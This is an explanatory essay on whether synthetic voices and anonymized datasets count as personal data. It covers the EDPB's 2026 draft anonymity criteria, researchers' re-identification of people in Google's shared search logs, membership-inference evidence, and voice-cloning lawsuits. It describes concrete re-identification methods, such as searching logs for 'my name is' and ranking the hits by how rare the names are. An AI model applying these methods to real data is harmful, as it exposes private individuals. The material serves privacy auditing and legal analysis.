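The three risks that Anonymeter's attacks imitate (singling out, linkability and inference) come from Opinion 05/2014 of the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor. The EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines keep three criteria but change all of them. The EDPB took comments on the draft from 8 July to 30 October 2026 and may revise it before adopting a final version. Organizations that judged a dataset anonymous under the 2014 Opinion before the new guidelines don't have to reassess it, though the EDPB calls periodic review good practice.

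**No Record Isolation** is met if the data contains no unique combination of attribute values that relates to one individual. A record here means everything in the data known to relate to the same person, so the podcaster's 300 recordings would form a single record. PPC Land describes an example from the draft in which five patients' records fail because each combination of sex, date of birth, postcode and diagnosis occurs only once. The criterion replaces the 2014 one on singling out, which didn't clearly separate being unique from being identifiable. In the draft, uniqueness is only a warning sign, and whether anyone can use it to single out a person is a separate question.

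**No Linkage** is met if nobody could link a person's record to another record that certainly or very likely relates to the same person. In 2014, being able to link two records about the same group of people was already a problem. The EDPB expects answers to an opinion survey to pass if they include no demographic details that could lead back to someone.

**No Inference** has changed the most. Under the 2014 Opinion, the test was whether someone could deduce an attribute with significant probability. Taken literally, that test rules out many useful statistics. The draft rules out only inferences that are specific and meaningful. A specific inference concerns a single identifiable person. A meaningful one could also affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the data in question, and could not have come from knowledge about the general population. If a bank learns from old loan records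 that people with certain traits often default, and then turns down a new applicant with those traits, the inference does not count against the anonymity of the old records, because the applicant was never in them.

The EDPB prefers to check whether an inference relies on a person's data by tracing how someone drew it. If that is impossible, the tester can produce the anonymized data twice, with and without the person's records, and see whether the inference works only when those records are included. Control groups and differential privacy are based on the same idea.

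In the draft, the EDPB also accepts that anonymization can succeed while the original individual-level data still exists. In 2014, the Working Party had taken the stricter position that if an organization kept the original data, a version with the identifying details removed or masked was still personal data. The change matters to a developer that wants to publish synthetic data and keep the recordings.

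### How good does an attack have to be?

An organization can apply the criteria in two ways. Under the contextual approach, it works out what data and tools each relevant party could obtain, so data may be anonymous for some parties and not others. This is the full legal test, but the assessor may overlook someone's capabilities and wrongly declare the data anonymous. Under the simplified approach, the assessor ignores differences between parties and asks whether anyone could carry out the attack. The more likely mistake here is to treat anonymous data as personal. The EDPB says that the simplified approach is not a separate legal standard, and that outsiders can't use it to prove that data is personal. The podcaster therefore couldn't win her case just by showing that some well-equipped attacker could succeed.

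The attack also has to be accurate, though not perfect. The EDPB requires a result that is "at least sufficiently close" and gives "a sufficiently high confidence in the circumstances at hand" for someone to distinguish people and treat them differently. Success against one person in a large dataset is enough, but the EDPB doesn't count an attack that infers the salaries of a company's employees and gets one right if the attacker can only guess which one.

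Many published scores don't show whether an attacker is in that position. In the clinic example, the attacker linked two of five patients correctly but couldn't tell which links were right, so the 40% success rate would probably not be enough. The attack by Lautraite and colleagues on the Avatar method is more serious because it also ranked its links by confidence, and 54% of its most confident links for the HIV trial were right. Whether 54% is "sufficiently high" depends on the circumstances. It would probably be enough for a scammer choosing whom to contact, but might not be for an insurer that needs to be sure.

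Data that passes all three criteria can count as anonymous, but failing one doesn't automatically make it personal. If a record is unique, the assessor asks whether someone could match it to a person and so single them out. If someone can link a record to another dataset, the assessor checks whether the combined information identifies the person and, if it doesn't, tests that information against the three criteria again. For example, two linked datasets might both contain a patient's sex, birth year and shortened postcode. If many people have the same values and the other dataset adds nothing more identifying, the patient may still be anonymous. An assessor who has used the simplified approach can also move on to the contextual one and ask whether anyone with access is reasonably likely to carry out the attack.

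### Google's search data

In July 2026 the European Commission set out how Google's parent company, Alphabet, must anonymize search data that it has to share with competing search engines under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms. Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Anonymous in Name Only*, attacked data treated this way and then applied the EDPB's criteria. Alphabet provided the data, paid the costs and has a stake in the outcome, since the Commission had rejected Alphabet's stricter method. But the attacks are simple and described in detail.

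Under the Commission's rules, Alphabet removes user identifiers and exact times but keeps the date. It deletes queries longer than 95% of the distinct queries in the same language in 2025. It also deletes queries containing a word or name that fewer than 50 signed-in users have searched for in 13 months. Each combination of location, language and device type must apply to at least 1,000 signed-in users. Contracts forbid recipients from re-identifying anyone.

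Sánchez and colleagues first counted the unique records among 4.87 billion from Ireland, covering six months. The query text alone was unique in 17.9% of records. With location, language and device type, the share was 24.3%, and with the date it was 43.8%, or more than two billion records. The data therefore fails No Record Isolation by a wide margin. The rules check each word and the location details separately, so a record made up entirely of common parts can still be unique.

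To test whether unique records could be linked to people, the researchers searched six months of data from Spain for phrases such as "my name is" and found 421,314 records. They had a language model rank the records by how rare the names were, then looked up the top 100 in public sources. They identified around a dozen people, including a lawyer who had written that she had suffered mistreatment. A separate ranking that put health-related queries first led them to a man who had asked whether he had anxiety and whose online profile showed that he worked in national defense. The experiments cost less than $50 in total.

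The dozen in 100 doesn't estimate the risk for an average user, because the ranking had picked the easiest cases out of hundreds of thousands. The researchers checked the matches against public records, not with the people themselves, so a few could be wrong. But the EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it, not just for the average user. The Commission had acknowledged that Alphabet's tests found re-identifications but discounted them because they were "not at scale", which is hard to reconcile with this standard.

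To test linkage, Sánchez and colleagues looked at queries in Icelandic, the rarest language in the Irish data. All of the roughly 50 unique Icelandic queries in March came from a single day, so one traveler had probably typed most or all of them. The queries covered a bank, healthcare facilities, a prescription drug and a school calendar. The data failed the linkage criterion even though the researchers could not name the traveler. The failure is still serious because a relative or colleague might recognize the traveler from the list. The researchers also grouped requests for directions that started from the same home postcode, and in two groups a family business registered at the address led them to its owner.

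They conclude that the data fails No Inference too, since many queries revealed health problems or other private matters about people they had identified. Their evidence for all three failures is strong under the simplified approach. The contextual approach also depends on whether a competing search engine, or someone who stole its data, is reasonably likely to run such searches. The low cost suggests that this is likely, and the EDPB allows contracts only a supporting role. Sánchez and colleagues argue that the law requires preventing every re-identification made with certainty. The draft is less strict because it allows an insignificant likelihood of re-identification.

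### Which measurements fit which criterion

Measurements from earlier tests cover parts of the legal test:

| Legal requirement | Closest measurement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | Share of people with a unique combination of attributes; singling-out rate | Whether the isolated record leads to a person |
| No Linkage | Linkability; true matches found at a very low false match rate | Whether the attacker can tell a right link from a wrong one |
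| No Inference | Attack rate corrected by a control group; differential privacy | Whether the inference could affect the person's interests |
| Insignificant likelihood for every person | Linkability computed for each person | How low is low enough, and what the next attacker will manage |
| Means reasonably likely to be used | None; the tester chooses an attacker | Cost, access and legal barriers |
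| Information relates to a person | None | Whether a chance likeness counts |

The table omits the equal error rate because it doesn't describe an attack on a particular person. Linkability is closer to No Linkage, but it is a success rate over many people, and "high likelihood" concerns an individual link. A likelihood ratio fits better because it can be combined with the number of suspects to give the probability that a particular match is right. The draft sets no numerical limit, but an authority could reasonably treat the 79% calculated earlier for voice disguise B2 differently from the 16% for B1.

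The singling-out rate of Vauquier and colleagues measures only isolation, and a tester should report how far it exceeds the 37% expected by chance. The French authority validated their framework against the 2014 criteria, and the framework would be worth rechecking once the new definitions are final.

Differential privacy is, in principle, the best match for No Inference. But the draft's "record" covers everything known about a person, so a developer must set epsilon per person rather than per recording. Control groups are easier to use but less exact, because they compare people in the training data with other people outside it, whereas the EDPB's comparison concerns the same person with and without their data. For the podcaster, an exact version would mean retraining the voice model without her 300 recordings, probably several times, because training varies from run to run.

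Scaled Overlap, the score for generated faces, doesn't fit any of the criteria well. It can show that a dataset as a whole is too close to its sources, which is useful evidence against a developer. But a good score can't support a claim of anonymity, because anonymity has to hold for every person.

### When is a model anonymous?

A model can be anonymous when its outputs aren't, and the reverse is also possible. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), written at the request of the Irish data protection authority, deals with models and concludes that those trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Training can leave information about people in a model's parameters, even though no file in the model contains a name or a recording.

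To accept a model as anonymous, an authority needs evidence that the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. These conditions apply to every person in the training data and take account of all the means reasonably likely to be used. A filter that blocks certain outputs can help prevent people from obtaining personal data through queries, but it doesn't protect a model that people can download. A developer may therefore need less testing for a model that only its employees can use.

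Some models are not anonymous because they are designed to reproduce personal data. The EDPB's example is a generative model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to imitate that person's voice. The company's model was trained on 1,000 people, but if it stores a list of numbers for each speaker that reproduces their voice, it is probably not anonymous either. If it only draws new voices from a distribution, the company has a better case for anonymity, but it still has to test whether the speakers' voices can be recovered.

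Whether a model is anonymous is a separate question from whether its outputs are, as voice cloning shows. If a customer uploads an episode of the podcast and generates a sentence in the podcaster's voice, that output relates to her and is personal data even if the model was not trained on her voice. A model can also retain traces of the speakers in its training data while a particular advertisement made with it reveals nothing about any of them.

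The EDPB lists tests that authorities may look for, including membership inference, attribute inference, regurgitation of training data and reconstruction. The list doesn't include comparing outputs with enrollment data, the most direct test of the podcaster's complaint, but it is open-ended, so a developer can add that test. The EDPB also warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. The VoicePrivacy results support this warning, since better attackers greatly reduced the measured protection of unchanged systems.

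The developer is responsible for documenting all this. If an authority can't confirm that the measures worked, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, as long as running it involves no personal data.

### The American approach

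US law relies more on lists. Under HIPAA, the federal privacy rule for health records, a hospital can treat records as de-identified once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier, provided it doesn't know that the rest could identify someone. The list includes names, voice prints, full-face photographs, full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes. Removing the last two would have stopped Sweeney from finding the governor's records the way she did. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small, which is closer to the European test. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get a written release before they collect someone's voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry, and people can sue under it whether or not the company's outputs are anonymous. A speaker in Illinois might not need to link any synthetic voice to herself, but she would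 have to persuade a court that the embedding the company computed from her recordings is a voiceprint.

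## What can a developer promise contributors, and what can a contributor prove?

The speakers in the example signed a consent form before they recorded anything. Suppose the company put four assurances in it. A tester can check each one:

| Promise | Test | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| "No output will sound like you" | Compare outputs with the contributor's recordings and with those of a control group | Listeners or a recognizer take an output for the contributor |
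| "Nobody can tell you took part" | Membership inference, run by the company on its own model | The attack flags contributors clearly more often than non-contributors |
| "Your recordings cannot be recovered" | Prompt the model with contributors' sentences and search the outputs for copies | One output copies a recording too closely for chance to explain |
| "You can withdraw later" | Compare the model after the withdrawal with one trained without the person | The model still imitates the person better than the comparison model does |

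These are all absolute statements. One bad result refutes them, while good results show only that the attacks somebody tried have failed.

The hardest promise to keep is that no output will sound like a contributor, because strangers sometimes sound alike. At a false match rate of 0.1%, comparing 100 catalogue voices with 1,000 contributors would produce about 100 matches by chance. If the company also lets customers clone a voice from a clip, a customer could use a clip of a contributor to produce output that sounds like them.

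The company could instead promise to discard any new voice that is closer to a contributor than the two most similar contributors are to each other. If an invented voice were another voice from the same population, it would belong to the closest pair among the 1,001 voices with probability 2/1,001, so the rule would discard about one harmless voice in 500. But the two most similar contributors may be sisters, and then a new voice could pass the check and still fool a contributor's friends. A stricter limit would reduce that risk but discard more harmless voices.

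The promise "Nobody can tell you took part" is also too broad, since the sound engineer and the person who paid the speakers can tell. For attacks on the model itself, differential privacy lets the company state a limit in advance. Under its basic form, the share of contributors an attack finds is at most e^ε times its false positive rate. With ε = 1 per person, an attacker who wrongly accuses 1% of non-contributors finds at most 2.7% of contributors. With ε = 4 the limit is 55%, so a company could truthfully advertise differential privacy even though its guarantee would allow an attacker to identify about half of its speakers.

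Most contributors would probably read a promise about recovered recordings as covering their words too, even if the model spoke them in somebody else's voice.

### Consent to something else

Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices, made promises about use instead. In 2019 and 2020, people using pseudonyms hired the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage through the freelance platform Fiverr. These clients later turned out to be Lovo employees or founders. According to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025), a law firm's account of the case, they repeatedly assured the actors that the recordings were for "internal, academic or test purposes" and explicitly ruled out commercial use. The actors say Lovo went on to sell clones of their voices. If a company sells a clone under its own name, a contributor can refute such a promise without a recognizer.

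Consent to anonymized use can fail less visibly. Under the GDPR, consent has to be specific and informed, so it covers only what the company told the person. Suppose the podcaster agreed that the company could use her recordings to build voices that nobody could link to her, and a tester then links a catalogue voice to her. The voice is probably personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for selling it, and her consent doesn't provide one because she never agreed to a linkable voice. The company can't rely on her having agreed to "AI training" in general either, since she may well have agreed only because she thought no risk would remain.

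The company may have believed its promise when it wrote the form. The measured protection of several VoicePrivacy systems fell sharply within two years, although the systems themselves had not changed. A consent form signed in 2024 could go out of date in the same way. It would be more honest to tell contributors what the company tested, which attacker it used, what the result was, and what it will do if a later attacker does better.

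### What withdrawal can mean

The GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawing it doesn't make earlier use of their data unlawful. A developer can easily delete the podcaster's 300 recordings and leave them out of the next model, but the current model's parameters still reflect whatever it learned from her. Removing that influence with certainty requires retraining without her recordings, because speaker unlearning mostly just stops a model from imitating someone.

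If 1% of the 1,000 speakers withdrew each year, the company would have to retrain ten times a year to honor each request immediately. Retraining once a year would cover all ten requests, but a speaker who withdrew just after it would wait almost twelve months. Retraining doesn't change copies of the old model that customers have downloaded, or advertisements already on the air. It can also undermine the promise that nobody can tell who took part, since anyone with both versions can check whose voice the new one imitates less well.

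The promise "you can withdraw later" is too vague to test. The company could instead promise to delete the recordings within 30 days, start no new training with them, and retire existing models by a stated date, and disclose that it can't recall released copies. An auditor can check most of that from the company's records. The comparison in the table can test whether the retired model's successor still reflects the person's recordings, but only the company can easily run it.

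### The missing model

The podcaster has only the outputs and her own recordings, and wants to convince a judge that the company trained on those recordings. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that no membership inference attack can prove this for a large commercial model.

Their argument starts from what a false positive would be in her case. Let x be her recordings, f the model, and T(f, x) the score that the attack computes. She accuses the company if the score falls in a range S of suspicious values. The false positive rate is then

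FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], taken over models f trained without x

To estimate the rate, somebody would have to train the company's model many times on everything except her recordings and count how often those same recordings still got a suspicious score. She doesn't know what else was in the training data or exactly how the company trained the model, and even if she did, she could hardly afford the computing.

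Testers usually keep the one existing model and vary the person instead. They run the attack on people known not to be in the training data and count how many it wrongly flags. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this method fails completely. Suppose that models not trained on x have an error on it of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, depending on chance in training, and always have an error of 1 on every other example outside their training data. A tester who concludes that an example was in the training data whenever the error is below 0.5 will measure a false positive rate of zero on the other examples, but the true rate for x is 50%. With voices, x might be a recording of someone whose ordinary accent and pitch many models can imitate well without having been trained on her voice.

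The other people may also differ from her in ways unrelated to training. For known non-members, owners of news articles have used articles published after a model's cutoff date, when its developer stopped collecting data. But those articles mention later events, so a model may respond to them differently for that reason alone. Some researchers therefore compare material from just before and just after the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues object that a developer's stated date may be wrong, that the developer may have collected a given source long before that date, and that the method doesn't help anyone whose work came out earlier.

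Another idea is to compare a published work with versions that the author kept private. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne instead. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data included reviews and fan pages about him, so the preference wouldn't prove that it trained on the novels. This objection seems weaker for voices. If the company's training data included clips of the podcaster that fans had reposted, the company did train on her voice, even though it never downloaded her episodes.

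*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) also found that the attacks often mistook data outside the training set for training data when it resembled something in the set. A voice actor could therefore get a suspicious score because the company had trained on her sister's voice. Rezaei and Liu suggest that a company accused in court could discredit an auditor by demonstrating such errors to the judge.

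Zhang and colleagues are right, I think, about an accusation that rests on a score alone, against a large model with undisclosed training data.

The argument is less decisive when a company has fine-tuned a public model on a small number of speakers. The original model, and copies of it fine-tuned on other people's recordings, come fairly close to the missing model. A civil court also asks only whether a claim is more likely true than not, and it can weigh a score together with an invoice or an email. A good score might also help persuade the court to order the company to disclose its list of training speakers, which would settle the matter without statistics.

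### Ten thousand people test themselves

A voice actor who runs such a test and scores above a threshold with a false positive rate of 1% can't be 99% certain of having taken part, because the certainty also depends on who else could have run the test. If 10,000 people test themselves and none of them took part, about 100 will still score above the threshold. Each of them, seeing only their own score, will seem to have proof that they took part.

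If some of them did take part, the share of accusations that are correct depends on how many did. For the share of members found, the table uses 85.3%, which Cai and colleagues' attack achieved at this rate in one of its better results.

| Took part, out of 10,000 | Correct accusations | Wrong accusations | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 50 | 43 | about 100 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 853 | 90 | 90% |
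| 5,000 | 4,265 | 50 | 99% |

An actor who once recorded for the company may belong in the bottom row, while one who only finds a voice familiar may belong near the top. A threshold with a false positive rate of 0.01% would cut the 100 wrong accusations to one, but measuring a rate that low requires testing well over 10,000 outsiders. The 1% rate is also an average over other people, so by Zhang and colleagues' argument, the rate for this particular actor could be far higher.

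### Evidence planned in advance

Zhang and colleagues also describe three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. The owner can plant a *canary*, a piece of data drawn at random from a set X of equally likely candidates. A news site might add a random nine-digit number to each article. Once the model is out, the owner ranks all the candidates by how familiar the model seems with them, and accuses the developer if the planted one is among the top k. For any given model, at most k candidates can be in the top k. If the developer didn't train on the canary, the model can't depend on the draw, so

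FPR ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of candidates. Nobody has to retrain anything, because the random draw supplies the comparison.

The podcaster could adapt this to speech. She records 100 nonsense sentences in one session, draws one at random, gives the company only that one and leaves the other 99 with a notary. Later she gives the model each of the 100 recordings and asks it to repeat the sentence. If it reproduces the submitted sentence best, the false positive rate is at most 1%. An easily imitated voice doesn't raise this rate, because all 100 recordings are in her voice.

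A single recording among 300,000 may leave too faint a trace, so she could randomize several. Suppose she records 20 pairs of sentences and flips a coin to decide which sentence in each pair to submit. If the company never trained on her submissions, the model is as likely to do better on the sentence she kept as on the one she sent. It would do better on the submitted sentence in 15 or more of the 20 pairs only 2.1% of the time, and in 17 or more only 0.13% of the time. The company might discard odd sentences when it cleans its data, which would hide her participation but wouldn't produce a false accusation. She has to plan this before she hands over the recordings, so it doesn't help with episodes that have been online for years, although she could start now by recording two versions of each sign-off and airing one at random.

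An owner can also watermark data by hiding a statistical signal in it. In the text example that Zhang and colleagues use, a secret key marks some words as "green". The passage contains 28 green words when about 9 would be expected by chance, and a count that high would occur by chance about 7 times in 100 trillion. They report that such a signal can survive training when only 5% of the training text carries it. A watermark for speech would need to survive a voice model's conversion of sound into codes, which is a different engineering problem.

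The third kind of evidence is a verbatim copy. If the owner tries a set P of prompts, and U is the set of equally plausible outputs, the chance that an innocent model produces the owner's data is roughly

FPR ≲ |P| / |U|

Suppose a ten-second recording contains 20 pauses and drawn-out sounds, each of which could plausibly have had any of four lengths. That gives 4^20, or about a trillion, possible timings. If the podcaster tries 1,000 prompts, the chance that any output matches all 20 by coincidence is about one in a billion. Real timings aren't independent or equally likely, so the true chance would be higher, but it could be many times higher and still be very small.

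However, the prompt must not contain the content it is meant to extract. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model asked to repeat a random string will do so whether or not it was trained on that string. The voice membership test described earlier gives the model the recording in question, so a close copy there doesn't count as extraction. To show extraction, the podcaster would have to prompt with the text alone or with a clip of a different sentence.

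### What the disputes have turned on

The actors in the Lovo case had delivered their recordings to the company, so they didn't need a membership test to show that it had them. According to Law360's *Lehrman et al v. Lovo, Inc*, Lovo instead argued in July 2024 that the actors had not plausibly claimed that the voices they heard on YouTube and elsewhere were theirs and not synthetic ones.

In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken let the claims for breach of contract and violation of the right of publicity go ahead and dismissed the federal trademark claims and most of the copyright claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025). The right of publicity is a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. Oetken was deciding whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a case, so he did not weigh voice comparisons.

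The actors then filed a new version of their claim that the training itself infringed copyright, and Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss it, according to the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Lovo filed for liquidation on 27 May 2026, according to the *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026), and Oetken paused the case the next day, so the hearing planned for 16 June did not take place. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) puts the company's estimated assets at $245,224. Even a well-documented promise may be worth little if the company that made it has no money.

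David Greene, a former host on the American public radio network NPR, has no such paper trail. In his *Complaint* against Google, Greene (2026) says the male voice in NotebookLM, a product that turns documents into podcasts, imitates his. A forensic company compared the two voices and reported a score of 53 to 60% on a scale from −100 to 100%. The company considers anything above 50% "relatively high" evidence of a single speaker. Its chief executive concluded that Google had trained the model on Greene's voice. Google says the voice is based on a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*.

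The score is decent evidence that the voices are similar but weak evidence that the model was trained on Greene's recordings. The 53 to 60% figure isn't a probability, since the scale runs below zero. The forensic company also checked other NPR hosts and found little or no similarity, which suggests that the resemblance isn't just a shared public radio style. But men who sound like Greene would be more useful controls. Listeners had already picked him out of all the broadcasters they knew because he sounded like the NotebookLM voice, so a high score was to be expected whether or not Google trained on his recordings. The best test would be to score the hired actor against the NotebookLM voice. A score far above Greene's would support Google's explanation, and one no higher than Greene's would cast serious doubt on it.

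Greene may not need to prove training. He argues that Google made the voice sound like his "regardless of the precise technical means used". Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copied recordings and so federal copyright law overrode Greene's state claims. Judge Charles Breyer disagreed and sent it back to state court in July 2026. He reasoned in the *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the claims concern the product's output, not its input. He compared the case to *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), in which the defendant had hired a singer to sound like the plaintiff. In October 2026, a California judge rejected Google's demurrer, an argument that a lawsuit fails even if the facts it alleges are true, so the case is going ahead, as Coats (2026) reports in *Google Must Answer Former NPR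 Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*.

A Japanese court has already ruled on similar grounds. The voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda sued over a TikTok account that had narrated more than 180 videos in a voice like his. The defendant argued that the voice was AI-generated and merely sounded like Tsuda's. On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court held that unauthorized use with an obvious intention to exploit the commercial appeal of his voice infringes his publicity rights (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*). It refused to order the videos deleted only because the account had already closed. Resemblance and commercial intent can therefore be enough for a well-known voice. The podcaster might succeed this way if enough listeners recognize her, but an unknown contributor has little commercial appeal to exploit.

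The Illinois suits concern the voice data used to train models. In May 2026, a group of Chicago journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine class actions in federal court, Capitol News Illinois reported. The defendants are Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* summarizes the complaints, which accuse the companies of building voice systems from voiceprints without written consent, notice or a published policy on how long they keep the data. The plaintiffs in the Nvidia suit say the company took the voiceprints from public recordings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026). MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that both companies had asked the judges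 to dismiss the cases against them by early August.

These plaintiffs have to prove that a company processed their recordings and that what it computed counts as a voiceprint. Company records could be much better evidence of both than any attack on the finished model. In an older Illinois case against Amazon, the class is people who used Alexa's Voice ID feature, so Amazon's account records should show who belongs to it. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128* (2025) puts the damages at $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. With 1.2 million people in the class, even one negligent violation each would come to $1.2 billion.

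In 2026 a federal judge in California refused to end an Illinois woman's suit against Meta because the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her (Law360, *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*). In September, Meta won the dismissal of a separate suit because the plaintiff had authorized the use of his voice data (Kimery 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). If the podcaster's form plainly allowed the company to compute an embedding from her recordings, an Illinois claim over that embedding could fail for the same reason, even if the company broke its promise about what the outputs would sound like.

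## How should a privacy audit of a generative model be built?

A contributor who plans ahead can produce strong evidence about her own recordings with a few coin flips. A developer can do the same for all its contributors at once, because it decides whose recordings go into the training data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu et al., 2025), a guide written mostly by Google researchers, recommends empirical privacy auditing, in which developers attack their own models, or the data those models produce, and measure how well the attacks succeed. The voice company could audit its catalogue in ten steps.

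### The steps and the failures they prevent

1. Write down the claim and the attacker. No test can refute "our voices belong to nobody". A test can refute "someone with ten minutes of a contributor's speech matches contributors to catalogue voices no more often than strangers". The company should also fix its thresholds now, or it could adjust them later until the model passes.

2. Decide what the attacker can see. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues distinguish attackers who have only the released data, attackers who can also run the generator, and attackers who know its inner workings. A company that sells 100 finished voices faces the first kind, but an audit against that attacker no longer suffices once customers can generate their own voices or download the model. Ponomareva and colleagues add that an audit of outputs covers only that batch, while an audit of the model also covers what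 it generates later.

3. Recruit twice as many people as the model needs, and flip a coin for each one to decide whether their recordings go into the training data. The others are the control group. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, compare such random assignment with a randomized controlled trial. It keeps other differences between the groups, such as a different recording studio, from looking like effects of training. The company should also keep some of each contributor's recordings out of training, to compare with the outputs.

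4. Generate many outputs, because copies may be rare. If one new voice in 10,000 is a near copy of a contributor, a test of 1,000 voices will miss it nine times out of ten, and a test of 30,000 voices will miss it one time in 20. Repetition also helps against a single person. When Cai and colleagues went from one generated version of each clip to nine, the share of training speakers they found at a 1% false positive rate rose from 82.3% to 87.1%.

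5. Train the recognizer on the generator's own output, because recognizers trained only on natural speech missed many speakers in the VoicePrivacy tests. Invented voices have no speaker labels to train on, but Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, found a way around this for text. They train a second language model on the generated text and check whether it assigns a higher probability to the original training examples than to comparable held-out ones. This can detect faint influences spread across the whole output, which a search for similar passages would miss. The company could likewise train a fresh speech model on its catalogue and test whether it imitates contributors better than controls, though nobody seems to have tried this with voices.

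6. Use several recognizers, because each has blind spots. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, had a language model rewrite collections of texts and then tried to tell from the results which originals it had received. For comments on New York Times articles, a comparison of meanings had an AUC of 0.93 and a search for shared word sequences 0.73. For a collection called Finance the order was reversed, with 0.53 and 0.65. The company should combine its recognizers by a rule that it fixes in advance and applies to the controls too.

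7. Pool everything about one person, as a real attacker would, and count one result per person. If the company treated the podcaster's 300 recordings as 300 separate tests, its results would look far more certain than they are.

8. Report the worst-off people as well as the average. Cai and colleagues found 88.1% of the men in the training data but 83.3% of the women at the same false positive rate. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) reports cases in which noise added for privacy left the remaining leakage more concentrated. The company should choose the groups in advance, since some group will always look bad by luck if it checks enough of them.

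9. Give intervals with every figure. Four links among contributors against one among controls is the same ratio as 40 against 10, but luck alone would produce a split at least that lopsided toward contributors about one time in five.

10. Keep the outputs, the recordings and the list of coin flips, and repeat the attack when attackers improve. The anonymization systems in the VoicePrivacy contest lost much of their measured protection without changing at all. A changed model also needs a new audit, because further training can alter what it reveals even if the new data are harmless, as Ponomareva and colleagues warn.

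### Forty links against ten

Suppose the company recruits 2,000 people and the coin puts 1,000 of them in the training data. The company counts a person as linked if any catalogue voice scores above the threshold against that person's held-back recordings. It links 40 contributors and 10 controls.

The model never trained on the controls, so their ten links are coincidences. The company should expect about ten coincidences among the contributors too. The remaining 30 or so links, or 3% of contributors, probably come from training. If training had made no difference, each of the 50 linked people would have been equally likely to come from either group, and 40 or more would have come from the contributors in only about one in 84,000 audits. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1.6 to 4.4 percentage points, so training probably exposed between 16 and 44 people.

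The company can't tell which 30 of the 40 contributors were linked because of training, so the probability for each is about three in four. It would be sensible to withdraw every voice that matched one of the 40, even though some are harmless. The same test would then find no links, because every voice it had matched would be gone. The company would have to check the remaining voices with a different recognizer or new recordings.

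Without a control group, the company would have reported 40 leaks. This mistake can be large in practice. Amin and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on half of the Finance collection, which contains invented names, phone numbers and account details, and had it write 100,000 new texts. Of the personal details that belonged to only one record in the whole collection, 492 from the training half and 271 from the unused half turned up in the new texts. By that measure, more than half of the 492 apparent leaks would have appeared even without training on those records.

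Amin and colleagues call such coincidences phantom disclosures and give three possible causes. The model may have learned a general pattern, such as a common area code. It may have learned what phone numbers look like before fine-tuning. Or its pretraining data may have included the held-out data, if they were public. The auditor doesn't need to know which cause applies, because the control group measures their combined effect.

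### No links at all

Now suppose the company has grown to 10,000 contributors, tests a random 1,000 of them, and links nobody. If the attack could link a share q of all contributors, the probability that all 1,000 would escape is

(1 − q)^1000 ≈ e^(−1000q)

This falls to 5% when 1000q = 3, because e^−3 is about 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if something hasn't happened in n independent trials, its rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Here the limit is 0.3%, so up to about 30 of the 10,000 contributors may still be linkable. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 are linkable, the company would need to test about 30,000 people and find no links, but it has only 10,000 contributors.

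The limit also applies only to the attack that the company tried. A weak attack would link nobody even in a catalogue full of copies, so the company should first check that its attack works. It could deliberately clone 20 contributors, hide the clones among the catalogue voices and count how many the attack finds. If the attack finds only 12, it would probably miss about 40% of such copies, and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 0.5%. Real leakage may be subtler than a deliberate clone, so the attack could still miss some even if it finds all 20.

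### A lower bound on epsilon

Differential privacy limits every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit of data and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

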